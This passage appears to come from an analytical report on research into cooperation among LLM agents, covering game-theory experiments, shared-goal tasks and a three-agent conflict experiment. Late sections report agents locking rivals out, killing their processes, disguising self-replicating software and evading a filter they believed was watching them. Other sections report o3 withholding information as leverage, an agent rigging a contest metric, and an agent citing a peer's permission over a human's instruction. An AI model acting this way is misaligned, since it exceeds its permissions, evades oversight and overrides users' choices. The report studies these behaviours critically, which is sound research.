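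Defecting in every round does not always earn a player the most in these games. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, with the usual payoffs, a player that always defects earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. One that cooperates until the last round and then defects earns 32, as it did earlier against GRIM. GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model, missed this gain because it cooperated in only 2 per cent of rounds after a partner had cooperated. Gemini 3 Pro came closer to the best response, cooperating in 54 per cent of ninth rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model, still cooperated in 57 per cent of tenth rounds. Whenever its partner also cooperated in that round, it earned two points less than it would have by defecting.

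### Longer memories

Threats to retaliate depend on memory, so a longer memory should help cooperation, or at least not harm it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Memory Curse* with seven openly available models, some from before 2025. They measured capability by how many past rounds an agent could see, from none to 80.

Copies of the same model played four repeated games for up to 500 rounds, with three runs of each setting. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player sends money, which grows before the other decides how much to return. In the traveller's dilemma, each player is tempted to claim slightly less than the other. The researchers told the agents to maximise their long-term reward and said that another round was very likely, typically with a probability of 99 per cent. This was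 well above the 50 per cent that GRIM players needed in the earlier example.

Agents that could not see past rounds mostly cooperated little, and showing them one or two rounds usually raised cooperation a great deal. With longer histories, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, which the researchers class as immune, it stayed at 95 per cent or more. The table gives cooperation rates for three of the models.

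| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, public goods game | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The larger GPT-OSS model avoided the problem in one game but had it as badly as the smaller model in the other, so size alone does not prevent it.

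To test whether the record's length or its content reduced cooperation, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The record stayed the same length, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. An agent that sees 80 rounds keeps reading about an old defection and may keep retaliating, while one that sees only two soon loses sight of it. When they paired agents with short and long memories in the same game, those with long memories cooperated less.

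Written reasoning generally made the decline worse. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it gave only its decision, but 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. The researchers chose the game with the largest gap for each model, so this is an extreme case. But it compares the same model with and without written reasoning, so it is better evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation than a comparison between GPT-4o and o1.

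The researchers suspected that agents with long records stop thinking about future rounds. They trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. When the trained model could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent in the public goods game and from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which it had not been trained on. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to look ahead.

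Reputations depend on records of past behaviour, but these results suggest that a full record of old offences can keep a conflict going. Designers who want agents to have reputations might do better to show only recent conduct, at least with models that keep retaliating long after an offence.

### When the resource is scarce

Some conflicts arise because a resource is scarce. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to request a resource, such as a charging slot for an electric car. The system could serve between one and six of them at a time. An agent scored a point for requesting when there was room for everyone who asked, or for holding back when there was not. Otherwise it lost a point. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, requesting does not benefit an agent if everyone else requests too, so the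 agents mainly have to avoid all making the same choice.

Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, agents decided by tossing a weighted coin. More sophisticated ones combined different language models, adjusted their behaviour after wins and losses, or also formed groups with similar agents. For each capacity, Johnson ran the three populations with different models 20 times, for 500 rounds each. When capacity was below about half of the population, the coin-tossers overloaded the system least often. When capacity was well above half, the most sophisticated populations did best and almost never overloaded the system.

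The crossover depends on whether the capacity is large enough for the groups of agents that act together. In the most sophisticated population, the seven agents typically sorted themselves into two opposing blocks of three and one loner. With two charging slots, a block of three causes an overload whenever all its members request one. With five, there is room for one block and the loner, so an overload occurs only if both blocks make requests at once, which is less likely because they tend to make opposite choices.

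If agents decide independently at random, each requesting a slot with probability equal to capacity divided by population, they overload the system in about 32 per cent of rounds with two slots and 36 per cent with five. Agents that act in blocks overload it more often than this when slots are scarce and less often when they are plentiful.

Johnson's title refers to "increasing intelligence", but the experiment did not compare weaker with stronger models in the usual sense. All the language models were tiny by current standards and came from families such as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Sophistication meant diversity, learning and group formation, and Johnson imposed the rules for forming groups on the models. The coin-tossers also had an advantage, because Johnson set their coin's odds using the capacity and the number of agents, which the language models did not know. The result is better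 evidence about correlated behaviour than about intelligence.

A companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), came closer to testing capability. It ran a similar game 43 times with three or four agents and one or two places. Larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, against 53.8 per cent for smaller ones such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that they did not fully control for other differences between the runs. Several of the models date from before 2025.

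Both sets of models did worse than coin-tossing, which would overload a system with three agents and one place in 26 per cent of rounds. But the agents had instructions to maximise their own score, which is different from protecting the system. Suppose each of the three agents requests the place with probability *p*. An agent that requests it scores if neither of the others does, which has probability (1 − *p*)². An agent that doesn't request it scores if both of the others do, which has probability *p*². These probabilities are equal when *p* is one half, so in equilibrium self-interested agents using the same probability would overload the system half the time. Some of the gap between the models and coin-tossing may therefore reflect the models' goal rather than poor reasoning.

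Scarcity also changed behaviour in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Four agents from one model family (GPT, Gemini or Grok) shared an energy reserve that refilled over time, and each had instructions to keep its own operations running. Agents from all three families preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet demand, but took too much when the researchers slowed the refilling below that rate. A designer might therefore prevent some conflicts by adding capacity, whatever model the agents use.

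### When every agent makes the same choice

Anthropic saw a more extreme shortage when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that asked for access 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent could hope to get ahead by asking more often, but when all of them did, hardly any jobs got through.

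Anthropic attributes this to conformity among copies of one model, which makes them likely to make the same mistakes. The job-queue run resembles Johnson's case of a large block and a small capacity, but it does not test his crossover because Anthropic reports no comparison with a system that had spare bandwidth.

The team also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic does not give the payoffs, the number of runs or whether the agents knew when the game would end. If they knew, backward induction would predict that they defect together towards the end. Otherwise, they gave up future gains by defecting. In principle, identical agents could just as easily have all cooperated, so conformity alone does not explain why they defected.

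More varied agents would be less likely to flood a queue together, but variety can prevent cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, as it did when GRIM met TAT-FOR-TIT. The value of variety depends on whether agents need to act alike or differently to succeed.

### Which reading the games support

These games clearly support the mildest reading, that capability is not sufficient for cooperation. GPT-OSS-120B could cooperate perfectly in one repeated game but almost stopped contributing in another, even though it was instructed to seek long-term rewards and told that play would probably continue. Self-interest is not the only obstacle, since *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes models that fail to collaborate even when helping would not disadvantage them.

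The claim that capability reduces cooperation has much less support. The largest drops come from comparisons between separately trained models, which differed in other aspects of training as well as reasoning. When researchers changed only the amount of reasoning in one model, the results were mixed. Cooperation fell slightly in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hardly changed in Claude Haiku 4.5 and collapsed in Llama-3.3-70B's trust game, while contributions rose in o3-mini. Reasoning can reduce cooperation under some conditions, but these experiments do not show that it usually does. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of shared-resource games, including a fishing game, in which the smaller models were the ones that depleted the resource.

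Games played only once are especially poor evidence for this reading, because defecting in them may be the correct move. The six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in such games. Repeated games are more informative if researchers report what each agent could have earned by playing differently. Without that information, a model that exploits a naive partner can have the same cooperation rate as one that provokes retaliation that leaves both players worse off.

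The remaining possibility is that capability does not predict cooperation at all. The opposite trends at OpenAI and Google are consistent with this, as is the small effect of thinking modes in Affonso's data. The higher average for frontier models is only weak evidence against it, because those models faced different partners. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also warns that its results, like those of many similar studies, depend on the prompt, the context and the exact model. A proper test would give weaker and stronger models from several developers the same partners, payoffs and instructions, and would turn reasoning on and off within each model.

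## Experiments with agents that share a goal

A model that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may do so because defecting gives it a higher payoff. Researchers can rule out this explanation by giving every agent the same goal and letting agents help each other at no loss to themselves. If the group still does badly, its members either cannot do the work or are able to help but do not.

### Help that costs nothing

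In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut have ten copies of one model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The researchers spread 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and department budgets, among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces chosen at random from the 100, so agents usually need pieces that others hold. A public directory shows who holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks. It can take as many actions as it likes without penalty, and it keeps whatever it sends.

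An agent earns $10,000 for submitting a finished task, and the agents that supplied the pieces earn nothing. The researchers told all the agents to cooperate and to maximise the company's total revenue. An agent that follows this instruction should answer every request. Even an agent that maximised only its own revenue would lose nothing directly by answering.

Agents that play perfectly request everything they need in one round and submit both of their tasks in the next. At that rate, ten agents complete 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this rule averaged slightly more, 204, because copies of the pieces spread and agents sometimes already held what they needed.

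The researchers ran eight models five times each. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have since surpassed them. The table shows the tasks they completed as a share of the maximum of 204, first in normal play and then with one half of the exchange automated.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
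| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

In normal play, o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as o3, a more capable model. Yadav and colleagues also compared each model's output with its score on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. The correlation was 0.16, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They conclude that capability does not predict cooperation.

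Eight models are too few to establish that. On the scale usually used to calculate a correlation's margin of error, 0.16 stays at about 0.16 and the standard error is 1/√(8 − 3), or about 0.45. The 95 per cent interval on that scale is 0.16 ± 0.88, which converts back to correlations from about −0.61 to 0.78. More capable models could therefore be much worse at this task, or much better. The paper's title suggests that they are worse, but the estimate is slightly positive. The estimate is also based on completed tasks, which depend on competence as well as willingness to help.

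### Unwilling or unable

The automated versions try to separate two causes of poor results. When the system requests every missing piece for the agents, a poor result should mean that agents are not replying. When the system answers every request, a poor result should mean that agents fail to ask for what they need or to submit what they have finished.

Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 86 per cent of the ceiling when it only had to reply and submit, but 26 per cent when it also had to ask. It was willing to help but bad at requesting help. By contrast, o3 was good at requesting help but unwilling to give it. It evidently understood the task, because it came close to the ceiling when the system supplied the pieces.

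The agents' private notes suggest why o3 did so badly in normal play. About 39 per cent of its notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of those by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one, o3 wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip". In another, it planned to wait for replies before sending anything. Withholding could help an agent indirectly if others handed over their pieces in exchange, but it went against the instruction to maximise total revenue. It also works badly in a group of ten copies, since they may all wait for another to send first. A model's notes may rationalise its choices rather than cause them, though here they fit what the agents did.

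The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. Its output fell from 50.4 to 17.2 per cent of the ceiling when its requests were automated, which should have helped it or at worst made no difference. Yadav and colleagues treat this as withholding, but o3-mini still answered 76.5 per cent of requests. The share of ready tasks that it submitted also fell, from 95.4 to 60.7 per cent, and an agent doesn't need anyone's cooperation to submit a ready task because it already holds all four pieces. Only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's notes contained withholding or bargaining language, although those notes may come from different runs, because the task totals reported with them don't match the main results.

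Overload seems a more likely explanation. In every round, the system sent requests to the listed holders of every missing piece, so each agent may have had many messages to read, including requests that another agent had already answered. GPT-5-mini's submissions dropped similarly, from 95 to 71 per cent of its ready tasks. Sending each request to only one holder would test this. Until someone does, the two models' low scores with automated requests are weak evidence that they were unwilling to help.

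The researchers also doubled the group to 20 agents and report that the share of ready tasks submitted collapsed for nearly every model. However, their percentages for the larger groups are total tasks divided by 400, which measures overall output rather than the share of ready tasks submitted. When both group sizes are measured the same way, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65 to 51 per cent of the ceiling as the group grew, o3-mini fell from 50 to 47 per cent, and o3 hardly changed. Group size affected some models, but much less than the reported collapse implies.

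### Three cheap remedies

Yadav and colleagues then changed the environment in three ways without changing the models. First, they gave agents an explicit protocol to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks at once. Second, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. Third, they hid the other agents' earnings, along with public notices and each agent's own earlier notes. The table gives the results as shares of the same ceiling.

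| Model | Normal play | Protocol | Bonus for sharing | Others' results hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

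The bonus raised o3's output by 190.7 per cent, more than either of the other remedies, but still left it at about half of the ceiling. The researchers expected payments to help unwilling agents and protocols to help those that struggled with the work. The results for o3 fit that expectation, but those for GPT-5-mini do not. The researchers' automated test had classed GPT-5-mini as unwilling, yet it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. Perhaps a protocol also makes clear to a reluctant agent that it is supposed to share.

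When others' results were hidden, o3-mini, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 each completed between a quarter and a half more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15 per cent, but that drop is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. The change also removed three kinds of information at once, so its effects cannot be traced to any one of them. A board that displays earnings may encourage agents to compete, so designers who want social pressure should think about which facts they make public. A record of who had answered requests might have a different effect, but the researchers did not test one.

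### Finding a route with half a map

Agents may also fail because they misunderstand each other. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half of the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents could talk in any format but had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent received both partial maps. Reaching the goal earned a score of 1, and partial progress earned less.

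Almost every model did worse paired with a copy of itself than alone, but larger models and reasoning models generally made better partners. Pairs of GPT-5 scored 0.99, pairs of GPT-5-mini 0.86 and pairs of GPT-5-nano 0.38. There were exceptions. Pairs of Grok-3, for example, scored 0.41, while pairs of the smaller Grok-3-mini scored 0.90.

The weaker pairs often failed because they had no shared way to describe the maze. In one exchange between two Grok-3 agents, one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. Neither noticed, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) read the same either way. o3 opened by writing out its map, stating its coordinate system and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes alone, but it opened by suggesting a move without saying how it would refer to positions. Its pairs scored 0.39, compared with 0.88 for o3.

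This suggests that a stronger agent could help weaker ones just by starting the conversation. When o3 wrote only the opening message and two weaker agents did the rest, the weaker agents did substantially better. o3 had seen only half of the map at that point, so it could not have given them the full route. Bringing o3 in later helped less, probably because it tended to copy the vague style the others had already adopted. When o3 was paired with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second.

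These results suggest that capability and coordination are related, at least where coordination depends on clear communication. They provide little evidence about willingness to help, because neither agent could reach the goal without the other. The prompt also included an instruction to hurry because the game was timed, which may have discouraged some agents from comparing maps first.

### Facts that only one agent knows

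In the maze, each agent could see that part of its map was missing, but agents in a real group may not know that others lack a fact they hold. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everybody knows favour the wrong choice, and members can find the right one only by pooling what each knows privately.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know facts that together imply a truck is blocking the tunnel. North Hill, which still has a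 driveway, is the right choice, but no agent can work that out alone.

Anthropic's test with scattered facts, described earlier, was of this kind, with 400 discussions per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents usually chose correctly, but groups of the other models did so at most 36 per cent of the time. A group choosing at random would have been right half the time, so discussion in the weaker groups mostly confirmed the misleading evidence. Anthropic concludes that performance on this task rises with intelligence, which fits poorly with its broader claim. But the rise depends heavily on one model, and every model came from the same company.

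In a wider comparison, Li and colleagues tested 15 models from four developers on 65 tasks. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Groups averaged 30.1 per cent, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in groups, at 67.1 per cent, but versions of GPT-5 did not substantially outperform the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini. GPT-4.1 had generated and screened most of the tasks, so the tasks may have suited some models more than others.

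People have the same difficulty. In three of the tasks, human groups chose correctly 38.5 per cent of the time after discussion, against 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts from the start. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 23.3 and 73.3 per cent. *Consilience* (2026) also cites a meta-analysis that found human groups spend much more time on facts they all know than on facts only one member knows.

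The agents' main problem was sharing what they knew. In 18 tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly only 3.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6 per cent. This looks more like a competence failure than a refusal to help, since nobody had told the agents that their information differed.

Forced disclosure would be impractical if each agent knew thousands of facts, so the researchers also tried a simpler procedure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the best evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 80 per cent, and two Gemini models improved to more than 70 per cent. Simply telling agents to share all their information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 46.7 per cent in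 the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

A remedy that helps one model can hurt another. Instructing one of four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. The Gemini agents were already pooling their facts well, and the dissenter apparently disrupted this. Designers therefore need to retest such procedures when they change models.

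### Building software together

Software projects are closer to the work that companies give to agents. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assigned two agents different features to build in the same codebase. The features were compatible, but their code often overlapped. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. The pair succeeded only if their changes fitted together and both features passed their tests.

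Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25 per cent of the 652 tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messages reduced direct clashes between the agents' edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents ignored questions, sent warnings too late and sometimes broke explicit promises about what they would change. The success rates of two weaker Qwen models fell less when they worked in pairs, but these models also succeeded much less often alone. A small drop from solo to group performance can therefore simply reflect a low solo success rate.

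Anthropic tried larger groups of 10 to 80 agents, which built a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic compared five Claude models on how many proposed changes the agents merged into the main version and how much each agent worked on files that others had also written.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged only a small share of their changes, and that share fell as the groups grew. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 proposals but closed only a small number. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

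Newer models thus clashed less, which is some evidence that this kind of coordination improves as models do. But keeping to separate files is not necessarily a failure, since human programmers also divide up work to avoid conflicts. All the groups made poor games, even those with high merge rates. The games had confusing interfaces and ran too fast for any human player to follow. The agents may have lacked the taste to design a good game, which would explain why assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

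Groups do better when their members depend less on one another. In another of Anthropic's tests, 45 Mythos Preview agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings on a forum. If one agent missed a flaw, the others could still carry on. The group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. Agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, but they were restricted to the projects' core code. About half of the group's discoveries lay outside that code, and within it the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. The group's main advantage was its freedom to choose where to look, although its members also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

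### Duplicated ideas

Copies of one model can waste effort even when they are all trying to help, because they tend to have the same ideas. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each make something impressive, more than half chose to build either a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could have compared plans, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

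In the maze experiments, the odds of disagreement were about 40 per cent lower for two identical agents than for comparable mixed pairs. But fewer disagreements did not always mean better results. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 when paired with its own copy, but 0.86 when paired with Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini opened the conversation. Two copies of Sonnet sometimes got stuck asking each other to confirm a move they had already agreed on.

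Most of these experiments put copies of one model together, so they may overstate how often mixed groups would duplicate work or come to a standstill. Anthropic expects less conformity outside the laboratory, where agents will have different backgrounds and come from different developers. Giving agents different starting information or start times might reduce conformity even among copies.

### The same models on different tasks

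If cooperativeness were a fixed trait of a model, the same models should do well in different tests. The table compares the six models for which Yadav and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues both report figures from groups or pairs of identical agents.

| Model | Free help: share of ceiling | Maze: score in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 0.48 |
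| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 0.76 |
| o3 | 16.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 0.39 |

The two rankings have a correlation of only 0.14. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, and Claude Sonnet 4's maze score is too low because its copies sometimes explored separately and the grading software could not follow them. Still, o3 was the best of the six in the maze and the second worst at giving free help.

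The way each test assigns credit may explain this. In the maze, both agents reach the goal or neither does, so o3 gains by sharing its map. In the imaginary company, a public board shows each agent's own revenue, and o3 began to bargain although it was told to maximise the total. If that is the reason, crediting every completed task to the whole group should make o3 more helpful. None of the three remedies assigned credit this way, since even the bonus went to individual senders.

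The behaviour of o3 is good evidence that capability is not sufficient for cooperation, because the agents could do the work and had instructions to help. The stronger claim that capability makes no difference is less well supported, since more capable models usually communicated better in the maze, Mythos 5 pooled scattered facts far better than other Claude models, and newer Claude models clashed less over code. The free-help experiment is too small to outweigh these results, and the scattered-facts tests across several developers show only that the trend has many exceptions.

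There is also good evidence that the environment matters. A protocol doubled GPT-5-mini's output, and after two rounds of structured discussion, groups that had almost always chosen wrongly usually chose well. These remedies worked through instructions, payments and rules for discussion. None gave agents a reputation to lose or let them exclude a partner that had refused to help, so they are stronger evidence for changing the environment than for social pressure in particular.

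## Three agents with incompatible instructions

In the maze and the imaginary company, every agent could succeed if the group worked well, but in Anthropic's conflict experiment, three agents had instructions that they could not all carry out. They worked on a server where each could undo the others' work. This experiment is Anthropic's main evidence for its claim that cooperativeness varies independently of other capabilities.

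### One program, three languages

Three copies of one Claude model each ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. One agent had to move this backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At the start, no agent knew that the others existed. Anthropic observed each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

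Anthropic writes that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but it does not describe the case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a similar fight among agents solving maths problems. A fault sometimes started several Mythos 5 agents in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many of them shut down the other agents' programs and tried to protect their own with false names and decoys. They wrongly believed that a filter was reading their reasoning and shutting them down for using certain words. Nobody had given these agents incompatible instructions, and the shared workspace and their mistaken belief were enough to start the fight. Anthropic found only one such case in its monitoring of internal use.

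In the planned experiment, Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. *Force* means one agent settled the conflict by locking the others out. *Passivity* means all but one agent refused to take any further part. A *truce*, as defined earlier, requires every agent to agree. Anthropic labelled the remaining episodes *not settled*. The table also shows what each outcome would normally mean for the users. These effects follow from the design, and Anthropic did not measure them.

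| How the episode ended | Language in place | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Force | The winning agent's | The winning agent |
| Passivity | The remaining agent's, if it finishes | Nobody, since the others gave up |
| Truce with an appeal to a human | Undecided | The human |
| Truce with a contest | The contest winner's | The agents together |
| Not settled | That of whichever agent acted last | Nobody |

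At most one user could get the language they requested in any of these cases. Counting satisfied users would rank force above an appeal to a human, because force satisfies one user while an appeal leaves all three waiting. However, only the appeal gives the users a say.

### From sabotage to apology

All the models quickly and wrongly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. The mistake was understandable, because an agent that found its version of the backend replaced couldn't tell from that alone whether a saboteur or a colleague with different instructions had done it. Once it retaliated, the others had real evidence of hostility, and their responses would have seemed to confirm its original assumption.

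The agents locked each other out of the server, wrote programs that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own software, sometimes as another agent's. Anthropic describes some of this software as self-replicating malware. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing its rivals' access, which it called "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the server unusable. Agents have more reason to think this way when whoever strikes first gains an advantage.

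In episodes that ended well, the agents often worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They stated their own goals and apologised for the damage, then removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. They apparently had no dedicated channel for messages, so they wrote to each other in shared text files or in the notes attached to code changes. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

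An agent that states its goal can correct a rival's mistaken belief that it is being sabotaged, but a saboteur could make the same statement. Removing harmful code is harder to fake because the others can check that the attacks have stopped. It also leaves the agent more exposed if the others keep attacking. Neither step decides which language the backend should use. Even when the agents understand each other perfectly, their instructions still conflict, and someone has to choose between them or find a procedure for choosing.

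### A contest with a likely winner

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents came up with such a procedure themselves, the speed contest described earlier. In one case, the agent working on the Rust version proposed that everyone accept an objective test. In its private reasoning, it noted that Rust would probably win and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". As it looked for measures that would favour Rust, it reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents conceded after they lost.

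The losers' consent does not show that the contest was fair. Suppose control of the codebase is worth 1 to each agent. In a fight, each has a one-in-three chance of winning and loses 0.25 whatever the outcome, so fighting is worth about 0.08 to each. If the Rust agent finds a measure on which it wins 80 per cent of the time and the others win 10 per cent each, the contest is worth 0.1 to each of the others. That is far less than the 0.33 they would each get from a fair draw, but they still do better by accepting than by fighting.

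The contest is impressive evidence that agents can make and keep an agreement, but it is much less clear that the users benefited. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a blog post about the experiment, argues that although the truce succeeded, the delegation failed because the agents' agreement left out two users' requirements.

The post is right about who had the authority to decide, although choosing any single language would have disappointed two users. The agents' main mistake was to treat the result as final. They could have sent the same comparison to the users as advice. A user might have chosen Go because the company's programmers already know it, which a performance test would not measure.

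Anthropic reports a related mistake in ordinary use of Mythos 5. An agent cited a supervising agent's instruction as permission to edit a running job, although both agents had acknowledged that a human had told the first agent not to. Such misreadings of permission appeared in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses Anthropic monitored. But the contest involved the same confusion, since agents cannot release one another from their users' instructions.

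### Whether stronger models did better

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of episodes, or about 118 of 120. The 95 per cent margin of error runs from about 94 to just over 99 per cent, so luck does not plausibly explain the high rate. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but Anthropic's text gives no exact shares for these models. Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software, reports in its post *When Agents Fight* (2026) that 61 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's episodes and 60 per cent of Opus 4.6's ended by force. If those figures are right, at most about 40 per cent of either model's episodes ended in a truce.

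The more capable models also settled sooner. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models reached a resolution within two hours, while dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 still had no resolution after four hours.

These gaps may exaggerate the differences between individual agents, because a truce needs all three to agree. If each agent independently had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, the group would reach a truce in only 34 per cent of runs (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If each had a 99 per cent chance, the group would reach one in 97 per cent of runs. Real agents influence each other, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

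Despite Mythos 5's record, Anthropic writes that the ability to settle conflicts is "not strictly better in Mythos-class models", its most capable line, because these models often lock the other agents out first. Both findings can be true because Anthropic labels each run only by how the conflict ended. It counts some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 as truces even though one agent first won by force, because the agents then reversed the lockout and made a truce.

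Anthropic does not give the number of such runs. If half of Mythos 5's 118 truces followed a lockout, then lockouts occurred in at least 59 of its 120 runs, or 49 per cent, compared with at least 61 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 on Hyrax's figures. The two models would look fairly similar in how often they locked others out, but very different in how often they later let them back in. Hyrax concludes that the more capable models fought no less than the others, only faster, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this without the number of lockouts.

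Even that number would need careful interpretation, because more capable agents can carry out a lockout faster and more reliably. A low rate in a weaker model might reflect failed attempts and not restraint. Length matters too, since a lockout that may do no harm if it is brief could interrupt the work of everyone who depends on the server if it is long.

Mythos agents sometimes let their rivals back in after disabling them. A player in the game-theoretic models described earlier would have no reason to do this, so the reversals suggest that the agents gave some weight to the other agents' tasks or to what the users would have wanted.

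Anthropic's broader inference that cooperativeness and capability vary independently does not follow from these results. "Not strictly better" means only that more capable models do not do better in every respect or every comparison. They could still do better on average. Among the Claude models, two of the oldest did badly and the most capable did very well, which fits a positive trend with exceptions better than no relationship.

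### What differed besides capability

Even a positive trend would not show that greater capability caused the truces. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were less capable than Mythos 5, but they were also older and had been trained differently. In its June assessment, Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 on broad measures of alignment, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all its other earlier models. The two models that rarely made peace were therefore also less aligned than Mythos 5 by these measures, which could explain the results as well as their lower capability could.

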